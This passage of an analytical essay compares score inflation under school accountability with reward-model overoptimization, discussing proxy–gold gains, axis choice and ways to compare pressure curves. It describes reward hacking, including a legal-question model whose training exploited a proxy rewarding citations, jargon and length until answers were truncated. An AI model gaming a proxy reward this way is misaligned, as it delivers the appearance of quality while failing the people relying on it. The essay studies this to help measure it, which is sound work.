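| Kentucky, mathematics | Four times the NAEP gain | A quarter of the state gain | About 25% |
| Texas, reading, white pupils | 0.31 | 0.13 | 42% |
| Texas, reading, group with the largest gain | 0.49 | 0.15 | 31% |
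| Chicago, mathematics, against earlier trends | About 0.3 | Little or none | Near 0% |

The Texas figures probably understate score inflation on the state test. Klein and colleagues point out that some pupils may have already reached the top of that test, which would hide part of its gain. Texas also excluded more pupils with disabilities over the period, which may have inflated even the small NAEP gains. However, Koretz reports that comparisons of many states often, but not always, show a gap between state tests and NAEP.

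### The same share for a reward model

In a reward-model experiment, the carried-over share is the gain in the gold score divided by the gain in the proxy score, each measured in its own baseline standard deviations. Under the noise model, this share equals the correlation between the two scores, regardless of how strongly the proxy is optimized. If the proxy's error varies as much as the gold score, the gold score rises by half a point on average for each point gained on the proxy. The share is then 71 percent rather than 50 because the proxy has a larger standard deviation than the gold score.

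Changing a plot's units can change its slope. Gao and colleagues set the variance of the gold scores to 1, but they rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's preferences as closely as possible. The slopes on their plot are therefore not carried-over shares in this sense.

A share of 25 percent also means different things for a model and a school. With best-of-n, noise alone could produce it if the two scores have a correlation of 0.25, because selection favours answers with lucky errors. Kentucky didn't select its luckiest pupils, and random errors largely average out across thousands of children, so noise shouldn't make the gain on the state's test four times as large as the NAEP gain. That gap is much stronger evidence of gaming, or of a difference in what the two tests cover, than the same gap would be under best-of-n.

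Knowing what share of one measured gain carries over to the true goal isn't enough to tell whether overoptimization has begun. For a tilted policy with the curve 0.8s − 0.2s², the share is 60 percent at a measured gain of 1 standard deviation and 40 percent at 2, where the true goal peaks. At 3, the true goal is falling but still above its baseline, and the share is 20 percent. The Texas and Kentucky results each give one point on a curve, and that point could be on either side of a peak.

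Researchers who train models can record both scores at every step. *Better Call Reward* does this for an 8-billion-parameter model that answers yes-or-no legal questions. The target measure rewarded citations, legal jargon and length but not correctness. It rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over 476 training steps. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. It stayed near zero, so the carried-over share was about zero.

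The researchers' regret gap ended at only 1.1, though the target measure had risen by about 2.2 and the true reward had barely changed. The gap is noisy and reached nearly 2 at some points. Its rescaling factor is also hard to estimate if the true reward hardly varies early in training, which may explain part of the difference between 1.1 and 2.2.

Two policies can also have similar gaps between their proxy and gold scores even when the gap is a different share of each policy's measured gain. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap, but the larger policy's gold score improved less. The gap was therefore probably a larger share of the larger policy's measured gain.

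### The need for a second measure of the goal

The method works only if someone has an independent measure of the true goal, and the result can depend on which measure they choose. In *Better Call Reward*, the target measure kept rewarding length beyond the model's output limit, so responses grew until the limit cut off the final line, where the answer belonged. On the test questions, the share of properly formatted answers fell from 90 to 11 percent, and accuracy fell from 50 to 7 percent. But the true reward counts a missing answer as 0, and the published rates imply that it fell only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.035. The carried-over share is close to zero if a missing answer is neutral and strongly negative if it counts as a failure. The designers of the Kenyan scheme had to make a similar choice about pupils who missed the exam.

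Gold reward models stand in for human judges, who may prefer answers that only look good. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments don't capture this kind of overoptimization. They also warn that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated, so results from a synthetic setup might not transfer to real preferences. If the proxy and gold models share an error, exploiting it raises both scores and looks like real improvement.

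For schools, NAEP is probably the best audit test available in the United States, but Klein and colleagues note that it doesn't cover every subject or grade, doesn't run every year, and gives no scores for individual pupils or schools. Pupils may also try less hard when nothing depends on the result, though Klein and colleagues argue that this shouldn't bias gains if effort stays constant over time. Effort may have changed in Chicago, where pupils had new reasons to work hard on the Iowa test and perhaps fewer reasons to try on the state one.

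Scores on two tests can diverge even without much pressure. Koretz gives an example from Iowa in the 1970s, when eighth-graders' scores on one test fell nearly twice as fast as the same cohorts' scores on another test a year later. If scores on two tests rose at rates that different, only about half of the larger gain would seem to carry over to the other test, even if nobody had gamed either one. Koretz says the differences are usually smaller when stakes are low, but a fair study would still need an estimate of how much the two tests normally diverge.

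The Chicago tests also differed in content. The Iowa test emphasized computation more, while the state test presented many calculations as word problems and allowed several correct answers to some reading questions. After the policy began, pupils improved by 7.1 percentage points on the Iowa test's questions about number concepts but by only 4.3 on problem-solving. Jacob argues that such gains can still be valuable. A child who learns to add fractions has learned something, even if an audit test has few questions on fractions. A low carried-over share can therefore come from real but narrow learning as well as from tricks.

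The choice of comparison matters even more. Over the 1990s, Chicago's scores rose by similar amounts on the Iowa and state tests, which would make the carried-over share close to 100 percent instead of zero. The results differ because state test scores had begun to rise before the new policy, and only this calculation counts that earlier trend as part of the gain. Jacob thinks the data don't clearly support either conclusion.

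Texas has a similar problem, because NAEP scores were also rising nationally. White fourth-graders in Texas gained only 0.08 standard deviations more in reading than white fourth-graders across the country, and pupils of colour gained no more than their counterparts elsewhere. Subtracting the national trend from the Texas NAEP gains would lower the share for white pupils from 42 to 26 percent. But only Texas used the state test, so there is no national trend to subtract from the gains on that test. Experiments on models largely avoid this problem, since the original model doesn't improve while researchers train a copy of it.

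### A standard deviation of what?

Like a rank, a gain in standard deviations depends on the population used to calculate it. Klein and colleagues collected scores from about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. On the state mathematics test, the standard deviation was 13.6 points among pupils and 3.8 among school averages, so the same rise in points is about 3.6 times as large when expressed in school-level standard deviations.

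Dividing one gain by another often removes most of this problem. Klein and colleagues also gave the pupils a mathematics test with written answers, and its standard deviation was again about 3.6 times as large among pupils as among schools. Switching from pupils to schools would therefore barely change the share of a gain that carries over between these two tests. But the factor was 4.1 for the state reading test and 2.8 for a multiple-choice science test. If the science test were used to audit the reading test, a share of 40 percent calculated with pupil standard deviations would become 27 percent with school standard deviations.

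The same applies to prompts. Suppose answers to a single prompt have a standard deviation of 0.6, while answers across all prompts have a standard deviation of 1 because some prompts are harder than others. The gain from best-of-100 is then 2.5 standard deviations when measured against answers to the same prompt, but 1.5 when measured against answers to all prompts. The share also changes if differences between prompts account for more of the variation in the gold score than in the proxy score.

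Correlations also depend on the population, so they are a poor guide to how much of a gain will carry over. The state mathematics test correlated with the written one at 0.46 among the Texas pupils but at only 0.02 among the school averages. Under the noise model, the pupil data would predict that 46 percent of a gain carries over, and the school data 2 percent. Averaging scores by school normally strengthens correlations because random errors cancel out, and this happened with the three unrewarded tests. One explanation for the drop on the state test is that some schools prepared for it much more intensively than others did, but Klein and colleagues are reluctant to draw conclusions from only 20 schools.

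Pressure can also change the correlation. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of standardized tests, warned that continued use of a test would weaken its relationship with the wider goals of teaching. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, likewise argue that low-stakes evidence is not enough to justify using a test for accountability. An overseer who estimates the slope before introducing a bonus may therefore overestimate how much of a gain in the score will carry over to the goal.

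Many target measures also have a maximum, where the axis ends. The Texas mathematics test had 52 questions, and the pupils in the 20 schools averaged 38. A perfect score for every pupil would have raised the average by only 1.03 standard deviations, the same gain that best-of-4 produces when scores are normally distributed. The schools' curve can't be compared with a model's beyond that point.

### Equal gains from unequal pressure

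The measured gain depends on both how hard an overseer pushes and how easily people can raise the score. Kentucky's reading scores rose more in two years than Texas's did in four, although the judges who later compared the states' testing systems rated Texas as applying the most pressure and Kentucky the least. Their ratings also cover later years, so the comparison isn't exact, but it still shows that score gains can't be used to rank states by pressure.

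Kentucky's test was also new, and much of it required written answers or practical tasks. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, found that teachers attributed the initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge. Scores on an unfamiliar test can rise quickly even under modest pressure. The first study to detect score inflation, published in 1991, took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure but faced none of the tangible sanctions that later became common. Four years after the district changed its tests, third-grade mathematics scores were too high by half a school year.

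An overseer who has already measured the curve under one scheme may still be able to use the score as a warning. If the true goal began to fall once scores had risen by half a standard deviation, a similar rise under another scheme would be a good reason to run an audit test. But the plot doesn't help the overseer choose a scheme in advance. A district deciding between bonuses of $2 and $4 per point can't place either on the axis until the exam results arrive.

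## What can be said about the shape of the curves without a common scale?

No quantity tried so far puts bonuses and sample counts on one axis. Researchers can still plot the true goal against the pressure setting separately for each and compare the shapes of the curves, but those shapes depend partly on the choice of axis.

### One curve on four axes

The best-of-n equation from Gao and colleagues is R = d(α − β·d), where d = √K. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score R peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 5. Each value of d corresponds to one K, one sample count n and one average rank for the winning answer, so we can plot the same curve against any of them.

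| Point on the curve | Gold gain | √K | K in nats | n | Average rank of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Halfway up | 0.625 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Peak | 1.25 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 99.93% |
| Halfway down | 0.625 | 4.27 | 18.2 | 220 million | 99.9999995% |
| Back to zero | 0 | 5 | 25 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 99.9999999995% |

The curve is a symmetric parabola when plotted against √K. Against K, the peak comes a quarter of the way to the point where the gain disappears. Against n, the peak comes less than a hundred-millionth of the way to that point, so the curve looks like a sudden jump followed by a very long decline. Against the average rank, the curve looks like a long climb and then a nearly vertical drop, because everything after the peak happens in the last 0.07 of a percentage point. Best-of-n looks so symmetric in Gao and colleagues' plots because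 they used a square-root scale for K.

An overseer might want to know whether the harm speeds up as pressure increases, but the answer depends on how pressure is measured. The gold score falls by 0.4 between d = 3 and d = 4 and by 0.8 between d = 4 and d = 5, so the harm speeds up against d, which is √K. Over the same two intervals, it speeds up less against K, from 0.057 to 0.089 per nat, and slows down against n, from 0.017 to 0.000004 per million draws.

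Whether the results of direct alignment follow a parabola depends on the choice of axis as well as on the models. When Rafailov and colleagues fitted curves to these results, a quadratic in K had about twice the error of a quadratic in √K.

### What survives a change of axis

Replacing √K with K, n or a rank is a monotone transformation, so it moves the points of the curve sideways without changing their order or heights. All four versions therefore have a single turning point and the same maximum of 1.25, and a run that ends with a gain of 0.625 on the way down has lost half of the peak on every axis. Slope, curvature, symmetry, distance to the peak and type of growth all depend on how the axis spaces the points. For example, the early rise is close to a straight line against √K, a square root against K and roughly the square root of a logarithm against n.

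The features that survive can be enough to rule out a common axis. If two methods share a sufficient index, and researchers push both past the single peak in each curve, the curves must peak at the same height because they are the same function of the index. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. If that difference isn't noise, and best-of-n had passed its peak, then no index could be sufficient for those two methods.

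Invariance doesn't prevent averages from hiding differences between people or prompts. If half the teachers in a district improve learning most at a bonus of $2 per point and the other half at $8, the average curve could have two peaks or one broad one, depending on how sharply each group's curve falls. Researchers then can't infer much about any one teacher from the number of turning points in the average. They can also miss a turning point that lies between two tested settings, or mistake noise for one.

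### The vertical axis can stretch too

So far only the horizontal axis has changed. But someone also chose the spacing of the exam marks and gold scores on the vertical axis, and psychologists have long known that this choice affects comparisons between curves.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines a memory experiment with two groups of subjects. Both groups recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the second group's recall falls further. This larger drop doesn't show that the second group forgets faster. Researchers care about the information in memory, and they usually know only that more information makes recall more likely. Depending on how recall relates to information, the second group could have lost more information than the first, the same amount or less.

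Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100-kilometre trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though both increases are 10 km/h.

An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Loftus shows that only a *crossover* interaction, in which the order itself reverses, survives every monotone transformation of the response. The earlier example of selection on noisy scores contains a crossover. The target measure with power-law errors did slightly better than the one with exponential errors among the top 4 percent, but much worse among the top 0.1 percent. No monotone transformation of the amount of selection, or of the averages, can undo that reversal, and an overseer could use it to choose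 between the two measures. Such a transformation could, however, undo a finding that the true goal falls *faster* under one kind of pressure than another.

Partial knowledge of a scale helps. Loftus finds that most interactions become interpretable if researchers know that recall rises with diminishing returns as information increases, even when they don't know the exact function. The same reasoning applies to pressure. Suppose each extra dollar of bonus moves behaviour less than the one before. If learning falls faster and faster as the bonus rises, it must also fall faster and faster as behaviour moves, because each later dollar reduces learning more while moving behaviour less.

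The ranking of two averages depends on the choice of scale more than Loftus's examples suggest. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, look at surveys that ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. In one invented example, 28 percent of group B are very happy and 19 percent are not too happy, while in group A both figures are 20 percent. A standard statistical model gives B the higher average but also the wider spread, so the least happy members of B are less happy than the least happy members of A. Stretching the bottom of the scale gives A the higher average, and the survey answers fit both versions of the scale equally well. In the published version of the paper, Bond and Lang (2019) checked nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that none met the conditions for ranking two groups without further assumptions.

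The same thing can happen to a gold score. Suppose optimization changes a model's answers as follows:

| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| After | 15% | 40% | 45% |

If a poor answer scores 0, a fair one 1 and a good one 2, the average rises from 1.20 to 1.30. If a poor answer scores −3 instead, the average falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Both scorings rank the three grades in the same order, but only the second shows overoptimization. Changing the spacing between scores on the true goal can therefore move a curve's peak or remove it, which no relabelling of the horizontal axis can do.

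Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that such reversals require an effect that differs across the distribution. In the example, optimization makes both good and poor answers more common. If it had raised the share of answers above *every* cut-off, the average would have risen under any scoring. Researchers can check this by publishing the whole distribution of gold scores at each level of pressure instead of only the average. A goal with two outcomes, such as a correct or an incorrect answer, avoids the problem because it has only one cut-off. The humps that Rafailov and colleagues found in win rates are therefore more reliable than humps in an average gold score.

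Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested whether changing the spacing of response scales could reverse the sign of results in 72 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals. They defined a measure of unevenness that runs from 0 for an evenly spaced scale to 1 for the most uneven one possible. In their experiment, people's use of such scales departed only mildly from even spacing. About 60 percent of the results could change sign if any spacing was allowed, but only about 20 percent could under a plausible spacing.

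The sizes of effects depended much more on the assumed spacing than their signs did. Under plausible spacings, the amount of income that would offset the effect of unemployment could vary by a factor of ten. An exchange rate between bonuses and nats would also be a ratio of effects, so it may be similarly sensitive to spacing. Kaiser and Lepinteur could ask people how they used the scale, but nobody has comparable evidence on which spacings are plausible for pressure, and the axes already in use range from √K to n.

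Bond and Lang mention another remedy, which they have used for school tests. They tied scores to how much education pupils later completed and the wages that usually go with it, so that each step on the scale has a meaning outside the test. But the conclusions can then depend on which outcome the researcher picks, and Bond and Lang wonder why one wouldn't study that outcome directly.

### Do schools and reward models follow the same curve?

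Suppose researchers tried several bonuses in schools and found that learning first rose and then fell. They might say that schools and reward models follow the same curve. The reason to take this seriously is that an overseer's most urgent questions are about order and height: whether more pressure eventually does harm, whether the goal ends up below where it started, and how much of the best result has been lost at the strongest pressure tried. Researchers can answer these questions for a school and a model, and compare the answers, without a common axis.

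The shape of a curve can also help narrow down why the true goal declines, whatever scale the horizontal axis uses. Independent noise with heavy tails can bring the true goal back towards its starting level. But no independent noise can push the average below that level, because an answer with a higher true goal always has at least as good a chance of a high score. A fall below the starting level must therefore have another cause, such as teachers who neglect material the exam doesn't cover, or errors that are largest among the worst answers.

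The case against is that a flexible enough axis can make almost any two humps match. Here are invented results from a district that tries four bonuses, matched to the curve d(1 − 0.2d). For a bonus whose gain is a share h of the peak, the matching point is

d = 2.5 · (1 ± √(1 − h)),

with a minus sign before the peak and a plus sign after it.

| Bonus per point | Gain in learning, in standard deviations | Share of the peak | Matching √K | Matching K in nats |
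|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| $2 | 0.10 | 100% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| $4 | 0.08 | 80% | 3.62 | 13.1 |
| $8 | 0.02 | 20% | 4.74 | 22.4 |

The perfect fit does not show that a $4 bonus is equivalent to 13.1 nats, because the same method would have fit other results perfectly too. If the gain at $4 had been 0.03, it would have assigned the bonus 21 nats. The data could have contradicted only the prediction of a single peak, and many unrelated processes have a single peak, since that requires only a benefit that comes early and a harm that grows.

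The objection seems right to me as far as *matching* goes, and the case for comparison seems right about *differences*.

If two curves have different numbers of turning points, or if only one of them ends below its baseline, their shapes differ whatever scale is used. A match is informative only if the researcher fixes the conversion from dollars to nats before looking at the curve it is supposed to explain. The school studies described earlier can't show whether the shapes match, because each supplies only one or two points.

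Other fields have faced the same problem and have developed stricter tests. Three of them could apply here.

### Conjoint measurement

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out when two different factors can share a scale, using only the order of the results. Their theory, *conjoint measurement*, asks whether there are numbers a for the levels of one factor and b for the levels of the other such that

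result = F(a + b),

where F is some increasing function. If so, the factors combine into one index, and a step in one has a fixed value in terms of the other.

The order of the results alone can refute this. Suppose a district combines three bonuses with three levels of stakes and records these gains on the rewarded exam, in standard deviations:

| Bonus per point | No stakes | Published results | Threat of closure |
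|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| $2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| $4 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

A $2 bonus with no stakes produces more than published results with no bonus (0.20 against 0.15), and a $4 bonus with published results produces more than a $2 bonus with a threat of closure (0.35 against 0.30). If the factors add up, then

a($2) + b(none) > a($0) + b(published)

a($4) + b(published) > a($2) + b(closure).

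Adding the two lines and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives

a($4) + b(none) > a($0) + b(closure).

But the $4 bonus alone produced 0.22 and the threat of closure alone produced 0.25. No choice of a, b and F can remove this discrepancy, so bonuses and stakes would not share an index in this district.

The result in such a test should be the measured gain, not the true goal, because the theory needs a result that keeps rising with the index. On the curve d(1 − 0.2d), increasing d from 1 to 2 raises the true goal from 0.8 to 1.2, but increasing d from 3 to 4 lowers it from 1.2 to 0.8. A bonus that adds one step to d would help at low stakes and harm at high stakes. This is a crossover interaction, and it would appear even though the effects of bonus and stakes on d simply add. Researchers would still have to check that an index built from the measured gain predicts the true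 goal.

Two-stage selection passes the conjoint measurement test exactly, because the sample counts multiply and so their logarithms add. Conjoint measurement would therefore give ln n as the natural scale for selection, without reference to KL divergence. A harder test for models would apply best-of-1, best-of-10 and best-of-100 to three checkpoints from one training run. This would show whether training and selection share an index.

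To include people, both kinds of pressure have to act on the same piece of work. For example, writers could start from the highest-scoring of n drafts by a language model and earn a bonus for each point that a reward model gives their essays. Three bonuses and three values of n would make nine groups, or about 5,000 writers if each group had 550 people, as in the key-pressing experiment. Even then, the bonuses would have to be far apart, because in that experiment the results for paying 4 and 10 cents differed by 43 points, about the standard error of the difference.

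### Test equating

Exam boards often need to compare scores from two tests that different groups of people took. If one group scores higher, its test may have been easier or its members more able. The usual solution is an *anchor*, a set of questions that both groups answer. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work, lists this among the standard designs for linking tests. The method assumes that the anchor accounts for all of the difference in ability between the groups, according to the *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to test-linking software.

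One simple version converts a score on test X to a score on the anchor, then converts that to a score on test Y. Suppose the first group averages 30 on X, with a standard deviation of 5, and 20 on the anchor, with a standard deviation of 4. A score of 35 on X is one standard deviation above average, which corresponds to 24 on the anchor. If the second group averages 22 on the anchor, also with a standard deviation of 4, then 24 is half a standard deviation above its average. On Y, where that group averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the equivalent score is 55.

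An anchor for pressure must be something researchers can apply to both people and models. Best-of-n is probably the best candidate, because they can collect ten human answers to a question and keep the highest-scoring one, just as they do with a model. They would measure the true goal for people under several bonuses, for the model under several amounts of training, and for both under best-of-n. If a $4 bonus has the same effect as best-of-10 among people, and 5 nats of training have the same effect as best-of-10 for the model, then $4 and 5 nats count as equal pressure. The matches must all come from the same side of the peak, since the true goal takes most of its values twice, once on each side.

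The weak point is the assumption that best-of-10 applies equal pressure in both groups, since a reward model may make different errors when scoring human answers than when scoring a model's.

Testing specialists also require more of a conversion than a shared anchor. It should be the same in different groups, so the bonus that matches best-of-10 should be similar for new and experienced writers. Reversing it should return the original score, which rules out ordinary statistical prediction. With a correlation of 0.5, a score one standard deviation above average on X predicts a score half a standard deviation above average on Y, which in turn predicts only a quarter of a standard deviation above average on X. Finally, it should not matter which of the two tests someone takes. For pressure, that is close to the sufficient-index test, since an overseer who cares only about the true goal should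 be indifferent between a bonus and the number of draws that matches it.

Human judges could link the two kinds of pressure instead. *Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007) describes how British exam boards applied comparative judgment, the method behind the pressure ratings of American states, to pairs of scripts from different boards. A judge's strictness doesn't matter, because it affects both scripts in a pair.

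Judges could compare descriptions of bonus schemes and training runs in the same way. But Bramley found that the most serious problem with the exam studies was that their design gave no way to convert a difference on the judges' scale into marks. A study of pressure would need to include the same scheme at several bonus sizes and the same model at several values of K. Otherwise, nobody could convert its scale into dollars or nats. Even then, the scale would measure how much pressure the judges perceive, which may not predict what happens to the true goal.

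### Relative potency

Pharmacologists compare an unfamiliar preparation of a drug with a standard one by giving several doses of each. If the two contain the same active substance at different strengths, a dose x of the new preparation should act like a dose ρ · x of the standard:

new(x) = standard(ρ · x).

The constant ρ is the *relative potency*. Since ln(ρ · x) = ln ρ + ln x, the two curves have the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of the dose, with one shifted along the axis by ln ρ. If the curves aren't parallel in this sense, no single number can convert one dose into the other.

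The equations from the OpenAI experiments fail this test when K is the dose. For best-of-n, the gold score returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the value of d at the peak, so K grows fourfold between the two points. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e times the value of d at the peak, so K grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. These ratios are the same for every α and β, so the curves can't be parallel, however good or bad the reward model is.

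The equations may not hold that far out, but they already differ much closer to the peak. When the gold score has lost 10 percent of its maximum gain, K is 1.7 times its value at the peak under best-of-n and 2.2 times under reinforcement learning, so no constant conversion factor between their nats would make the two curves match.

The invented school results that fitted so well would also have failed a test of relative potency. If a dollar of bonus had a fixed potency, each bonus in that table would match the same number of nats per dollar, but the figures are 0.5, 3.1, 3.3 and 2.8. They still vary with √K as the dose, at 0.73, 1.25, 0.90 and 0.59 per dollar. The researcher has to choose between K and √K in advance, because trying different axes until the curves line up would allow the same flexibility that made the first match worthless.

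A real test would need people and models to do the same task under the same target measure, with the same independent check on the true goal. A reasonable minimum would be four or five randomly assigned bonus sizes, some on each side of the peak, and a similar range of sample counts for the model. To pass, the two curves would have to reach the same height, and a single value of ρ would have to line up all the points. Points beyond the peak would be the hardest to justify collecting in a school, because the experimenter would have to offer bonuses expected to make pupils learn less. A short paid writing task would avoid this problem because the only harm would be worse essays.
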